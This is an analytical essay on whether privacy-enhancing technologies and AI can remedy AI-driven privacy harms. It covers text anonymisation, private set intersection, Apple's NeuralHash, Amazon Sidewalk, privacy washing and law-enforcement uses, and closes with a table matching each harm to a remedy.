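IAB Europe wants regulators to treat a company's use of PETs as evidence that it protects people. Some advocates go further and argue that AI can repair the privacy harms it causes. They are right about one important job, finding and removing identifying clues in text before anyone publishes it. AI does much less for people whose posts are already public, and almost nothing for victims of face recognition or fabricated images. Even a PET that works exactly as designed can help a company or government watch people more closely.

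### The argument at its strongest

Ward gives one of the fullest versions of the case, and AI companies have acted on parts of it. OpenAI, for example, released Privacy Filter for anyone to download. The argument starts from the fact that a model that can work out who wrote a letter can also identify the phrases that gave the writer away. Whoever holds the letter can run that attack before sharing it, then delete those phrases or make them vaguer. The attack costs a few dollars, so even a small clinic can afford it, and the clinic gets access to better models when attackers do.

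AI also reads faster than people. Ward puts human reading speed at about 240 words a minute. At that rate, one employee would need more than 1,300 years to read a terabyte of plain text. He says a language model could recognise a complaint form as medical data if the customer mentions an illness on it, while software that follows fixed rules might not. He also proposes using AI for privacy impact assessments, the reviews that many privacy laws require before risky uses of personal data, because human experts disagree about which risks are reasonable.

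For all this to repair the harms, five things have to be true:

- AI is as good at hiding people as at finding them.
- Defenders can act before attackers do.
- Protection is cheap enough for everyone who needs it.
- The organisations that hold personal data want to protect it.
- The harm comes from data that a defender controls.

### Hiding people is harder than finding them

The ability does carry over. The small model that Wen and Li trained on successful attacks protected interviews much better than Presidio did.

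But a defender has to find every clue, because an attacker may need only one. Suppose a letter contains n clues, each enough to identify the writer, and a tool finds each with probability r. If its misses are independent, at least one clue survives with probability 1 − rⁿ.

| Share of clues the tool finds | 5 clues | 10 clues | 20 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% (Privacy Filter's recall on medical text) | 63% | 86% | 98% |
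| 95% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The table overstates the danger for most letters, because many clues identify someone only in combination with others. A tool also tends to miss the same kinds of clue, so its failures would cluster in certain letters. Even so, a tool with 95% recall is much less safe than it sounds.

Defenders have one advantage over attackers because they already know whose records they are protecting. A hospital can tell at once whether a model has named the right patient, and can keep editing the note until the model fails. An outsider has to decide which guesses to believe, as researchers found when they tried to identify participants in Anthropic's interviews.

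Some of Ward's other examples are too optimistic. He writes that artificial records would have made Governor Weld's re-identification "extremely difficult, if not impossible", but a generator can reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly. He also suggests using a neural network to identify where a dataset needs less noise. If the network uses the private data to do this, its output can leak information unless the differential privacy guarantee covers it.

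His case for automated assessments relies partly on a report that 74% of data breaches involve a human element, such as sending a file to the wrong person. That doesn't show that AI would make fewer mistakes, and AI agents also send information to the wrong people. A model would probably judge similar cases more consistently than a group of experts, but if it overlooks a risk, it may overlook it in every assessment.

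### Moving first

Besides editing a text, a publisher can keep it private, let researchers read it only on a closed system, or release a summary. These options protect people better than masking does, and an attacker has no equivalent. Testing the text with an AI attack can help the publisher decide which to use.

The advantage shrinks once the text is public, because attackers keep improving after the text is fixed. In Desai and colleagues' test on Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 was right nearly twice as often as a model less than two months older. A publisher that had tested its comments with the older model would have badly underestimated the risk and could not have recalled the published copies.

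People posted most online writing before these models existed, and no editor checked it for clues about them. They can delete their old forum posts now, but not the copies in archives and datasets that others have made.

Differential privacy is the main exception, because it limits what even future attackers can learn from any one person's data. But the protection comes from random noise and a proof, and AI at most helps to check the proof or write artificial text from the noisy results. Differential privacy also doesn't suit a hospital that needs to share a patient's notes, although it works for publishing trends.

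### Who can pay, and who wants to

Removing details from text takes so little computing power that a tool such as Privacy Filter can do it on a laptop. Ward also hopes that AI will improve security at small businesses, for example by managing their encryption keys.

Stronger protections, such as training a language model with differential privacy, cost far more. Murphy and Shrishak argue that only a few large companies, which control operating systems, browsers and app stores, can realistically deploy modern PETs at scale. A small firm that wants such protection usually has to rent it from one of them.

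Companies may not want to protect people if it means having less data. Ward admits that it is hard to convince organisations to collect less when the data might be useful later. He answers that AI could show them they already have everything they need. That might work for a shop with ten years of unused records, but the same analysis could also show that more data would be profitable. Differentially private training also gives companies an incentive to collect data about more people.

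Even Ward, an advocate of PETs, looks to legislation as well as persuasion. He asks Congress for a federal privacy law that would limit data collection, and for public money for PETs. A bill to fund PET research passed the House of Representatives by a large majority in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

### Harm without anyone's file

A defender can only clean data it controls, so it can't help a woman if someone turns her public portrait into a fake intimate image.

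Inference causes a similar problem, because differential privacy still lets a model learn general patterns. Suppose a supermarket's model learns from a million customers that women who start buying certain vitamins and unscented lotion are often pregnant. Ana was never in the training data, but when she buys those products, the supermarket guesses she is pregnant and sends her adverts for prams.

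*You Still See Me* (Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian, 2024) uses this kind of case to question the usual trade-off between privacy and utility. If a model's purpose is to infer things about strangers, making it more useful also makes it more intrusive. Protecting the training data can even improve those inferences, because a model that ignores individual quirks may learn general patterns better.

### When the technique works and people are watched anyway

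Yew and colleagues argue that even if PETs deliver everything their designers promise, companies can use them to combine more data about people while claiming that privacy law doesn't apply because nobody saw any personal data.

Their main example uses private set intersection, a form of secure multi-party computation that finds the people who appear on two lists. In one common version, an advertising company and a card company do the following:

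1. Each company turns every customer's identifier into a number and raises it to a secret power.
2. They swap the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
3. They compare the two lists. A customer on both lists now has the same number on each.

If Ana's number is 3 and the secret powers are 2 and 5, one company calculates 3² = 9 and the other 3⁵ = 243. They swap results and each applies its own power to the other's, giving 9⁵ and 243², which both equal 59,049. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so neither company can work out the other's customers from the results. Depending on the design, the companies learn who is on both lists, or only a total, such as how much people spent after seeing an advert.

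In 2018 Mastercard sold customer data to Google so that Google could measure how its online adverts affected spending in physical shops. A Google spokesperson said that encryption prevented both sides from seeing personally identifiable information about each other's users. Yew and colleagues counter that encryption let advertisers follow people from the web into shops, because it removed the security and commercial worries that used to keep such data apart.

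How much this matters to any one shopper depends on the calculation's output. If Google received only totals, it learned whether an advert worked, but little about Ana. If a company trained a model on the combined records, it could use the model to target her. The deal is good evidence that encryption can make new tracking possible, but weaker evidence that it exposed individual shoppers.

PETs may also make it unclear who is responsible for processing personal data. Yew and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Veale's warning that federated learning could make phone owners unwitting "controllers", the parties responsible for the processing under the GDPR. A cloud company that uses homomorphic encryption can say it never saw readable data. But the GDPR defines a controller as whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and the company that designs the model usually decides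 both. Courts might well reject these excuses, but companies could still use them to delay a complaint for years.

### Two systems that kept their promises

Apple once planned to search for images of child sexual abuse among photographs people uploaded to its iCloud service. A system called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a short identifier on the user's phone. Apple would then compare that identifier with those of known abuse images held by a US child protection organisation, using cryptography that ran partly on the phone and partly on Apple's servers. Other cloud companies scan unencrypted photographs on their servers, so in one sense Apple's plan was more private.

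Murphy and Shrishak explain that critics objected because people might trick the system with altered images and because it could wrongly flag innocent ones. The larger danger was that it could search for anything on its list. If a government added a picture of a protest banner, the system would search for it in the same way, and the cryptography that hides the list from users would make the change hard to notice. Apple abandoned the plan, and in 2023 its director of user privacy said the company could not have built it without "ultimately imperilling the security and privacy" of its users.

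Apple's design protected innocent users' photographs from Apple, but its designers gave little thought to a state that might force Apple to misuse the system. Murphy and Shrishak see this as a common weakness. Designers list the attackers they want to stop, and often treat powerful platforms and governments as trustworthy.

Amazon's Sidewalk network is a different example, which Seda Gürses of Delft University of Technology analyzes in *PETs and AI* (De Cristofaro, Shrishak and colleagues, 2025), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. In 2021 Amazon remotely updated Echo speakers and Ring cameras to form a network that other companies' devices could use to get online. Amazon used PETs to hide some information about the owners, which let it make them a narrow promise of privacy. The network now covers 90% of the US population, and manufacturers that want to use it have to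 adapt their hardware, software and factories to Amazon's requirements. Much of Gürses's criticism is about market power, but she also argues that the network creates new flows of data, which the promise to the owners did not address.

### Privacy washing

In March 2025, computer scientists, lawyers, regulators and people from industry met at the Dagstuhl seminar to discuss privacy washing, and they identified three forms of it. A company can add a PET to a system whose purpose is harmful, use one to hide a harmful design in a system with a good purpose, or mislead people about what the PET does, for example by falsely advertising end-to-end encryption.

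One working group looked for ways to recognise a fake PET. It found four kinds of failure, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The technique doesn't address the threat | A shop encrypts its customer database and advertises this as protection against being profiled by the shop |
| The company overstates the protection | A firm calls artificial records anonymous without testing them |
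| The software is wrong | A clinic's program adds half the noise that its proof requires |
| The settings are wrong | A developer trains a model at ε = 100 and calls it private |

A less obvious way to overstate privacy protection is to reset the privacy budget. A company might advertise ε = 1 but start counting again every day. The daily values add up, so someone whose data it used every day for a year could have a total ε of 365, which guarantees almost no privacy.

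The group proposed a "privacy card", a short standard label listing the threat, the technique and how far the technique reduces the threat. A card for VaultGemma could give the threat as someone learning whether a given passage was in the training data, the technique as DP-SGD, and the limit on what they can learn as ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A reader could then see that the guarantee does not cover everything one person wrote. The group would call a product fake if any of its privacy claims named no attacker.

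Such cards would make false claims easier to catch. They would do less to prevent harmful uses, because an accurate card could accompany a system that tracks political opponents. De Cristofaro and colleagues also report concerns that companies use PETs to avoid scrutiny. A company might refuse someone's request for their data by saying that its encryption prevents it from finding the data, or build a system too complicated for any auditor to evaluate.

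### Unequal protection

Calvi, Malgieri and Kotzinos (2024) add three fairness objections in *The unfair side of Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. PETs may protect some groups less well than others, make discrimination harder to find, and strengthen the few companies that can afford them.

The evidence on text anonymisation supports the first objection, since Presidio left far more Spanish and Chinese speakers identifiable than English speakers. A leak can also harm some people more than others, since an exposed address is a nuisance for most people but may be deadly for someone hiding from a violent partner.

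To illustrate the second, suppose a lender rejects 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% from the rest. Nobody can calculate these rates without knowing which applicants belong to the group. If the lender deletes that information to protect privacy, the discrimination continues undetected. Yew and colleagues report that financial institutions have limited their collection of such data under the guise of privacy. They cite a 2022 proposal by the legal scholar Rory Van Loo that companies should meet a higher standard of proof before withholding data from regulators on privacy grounds. Where a company uses PETs, they think it may matter more whether these actually prevent an investigation, since researchers are developing ways to audit systems while the data stays protected.

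This objection applies more to deleting data than to PETs in general, because one PET, secure multi-party computation, can help uncover unfair treatment. In a project that began in 2013, Boston employers have used it several times to measure wage gaps by sex and race without showing anyone their payrolls. A similar study examined workplace culture, including diversity and staff retention, at 54 museums.

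### What defenders of PETs can reply

The Boston study is also the best argument against the claim that PETs serve surveillance. The employers would probably not have pooled their payrolls in readable form, so without encryption the city would know less about unequal pay. By contrast, banks will look for fraud and hospitals will study their patients whether or not they have good PETs, so there a PET only reduces the exposure.

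The reply is weaker where a PET makes a harmful practice possible or acceptable. If a PET cuts the harm from each use of data by 90% but leads companies to use data 20 times as often, the total harm doubles. Murphy and Shrishak observe that companies adopt PETs mainly for business reasons, including to process data in ways that the law or their customers would not otherwise have allowed. So a regulator who assesses a PET should ask what the company would have done without it.

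Defenders can also say that misuse calls for rules on what the techniques may be used for, since the same cryptography served both Boston's employers and Google's advertisers. Yew and colleagues largely agree. They accept the techniques' security guarantees and stress that they are criticizing the law, not the techniques. Participants in the Boston and museum studies knew in advance what data the researchers would use and exactly what they would calculate, and chose to contribute, whereas shoppers had no such choice about Google's deal with Mastercard.

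The GDPR already requires companies to use personal data only for stated purposes, but the requirement ends when the data become anonymous. Yew and colleagues would make that exemption conditional on a duty to everyone a system affects, whether or not their data helped to train it, so the supermarket would have a duty to Ana. They also point to software that can enforce a stated purpose by checking each calculation against a list of permitted ones, or by making data unreadable after a set time.

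At Dagstuhl, the computer scientist Asia Biega called written purposes a weak link in data protection and a tool for privacy washing. A purpose such as "improving our services" permits almost anything. Carmela Troncoso, one of the organisers, proposed designing systems so that they can serve only the purpose they were built for. Her approach would have ruled out Apple's scanner, which could search for any picture on its list.

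Supporters of PETs also accept that the techniques are not enough. The Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank that considers this a pivotal time to deploy PETs, concludes in *Privacy Enhancing Technologies* (2026) that they "cannot succeed in isolation". But it wants more legal certainty for innovators and blames many of the GDPR's difficulties on overcautious readings by non-experts, while critics want new duties. Both sides see a role for the law but disagree about whether it should mainly encourage PETs or restrict what companies do with them.

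People's own views of privacy are harder to satisfy. Yew and colleagues quote a participant in an earlier study of such techniques who said, "if there's privacy, then you're not using my data". Someone who thinks this way objects to their data being used at all, so encrypting it won't change their mind.

### One technique, two uses

Police and border agencies are interested in the same tools. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, worked with the EU police agency Europol to assess the opportunities and challenges that AI, encrypted computing and similar technologies create for police. The centre announced the assessment in September 2026 in *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement* (2026).

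Encrypted computing can reduce the personal data that a police search exposes. Suppose police want to know whether any of 500 suspects is among an airline's million passengers this month. Today they might ask for the whole passenger list. With private set intersection, they would learn only the matches, and the airline would not learn whom they were looking for. This would better protect the privacy of nearly a million travellers.

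The same search would also be much easier to justify and repeat. Police could run it against every airline, hotel and pharmacy, and argue each time that they had seen almost nobody's data. The airline would never see the names, so it could no longer notice if the list included journalists. The encryption would work the same way whether the list named murder suspects or reporters, so a court or an auditor would have to check it.

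Encryption protects a drug dealer's messages in the same way as a dissident's, so it can also hinder the police. The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security, whose members include Europol and the Joint Research Centre, counts end-to-end encryption among the PETs that can keep investigators with legal authority from getting digital evidence.

Security agencies have studied for some time how privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) can help. *EU research*, from the EU border agency Frontex, lists the agency's work on multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption as ways to support privacy and data protection. The Alan Turing Institute's *Implications of Emerging Privacy Enhancing Technologies for UK Surveillance Policy* (2022) found that PETs could encourage British intelligence agencies to share knowledge with outside partners. It also warned against deploying PETs before the parties trust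 one another, and said organisations should keep enough knowledge and control of the analysis to be accountable for it.

These questions are becoming more urgent in Europe. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports on a plan to give Europol unprecedented access to personal data about current and potential cross-border investigations. Encrypted searches could reduce how much of that data officers see, or lead politicians to approve searches they would otherwise have refused.

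### Harms and remedies

The table applies the four tests to the most promising remedy for each harm. A harm counts as prevented if the remedy passes the first three tests, reduced if it passes some of them only partly, and untouched if it fails any of them or if no PET applies. Usefulness has its own column because it affects whether anyone will adopt the remedy. Differential privacy never eliminates the risk completely, so "prevented" means that a strong guarantee holds if the software is correct.

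The brackets show what each remedy relies on. The two that prevent a harm rely on mathematics, while those that rely on AI at best reduce one.

| Harm | Remedy | Addresses the harm | Reaches the people harmed | Works against current attackers | Leaves data useful | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection from an app's users | Federated learning with secure aggregation (cryptography) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes, for small models | Reduced |
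| Collection from the public web | No PET | – | – | – | – | Untouched |
| Memorisation of text that appears once | Differential privacy in training (mathematics) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Prevented |
| Memorisation of repeated text | Differential privacy in training (mathematics) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reduced |
| Leaks from AI-written summaries | Summaries based on noisy counts (mathematics) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Prevented for a single conversation |
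| Traits inferred from someone's unpublished text | Rewriting (AI) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Reduced |
| Traits inferred from other people's data | No PET | – | – | – | – | Untouched |
| Re-identification from unpublished text | Attacking the text first and removing clues (AI) | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Reduced |
| Re-identification from public posts | Deleting old posts (a person or an AI agent) | Partly | Partly | No, if copies exist | Partly | Untouched where copies exist |
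| Face recognition | Cloaked photographs (AI) | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Untouched |
| Fabricated intimate images | No PET | – | – | – | – | Untouched |
| Leaks by AI agents | Giving the agent only the data a task needs (AI and fixed rules) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Reduced |
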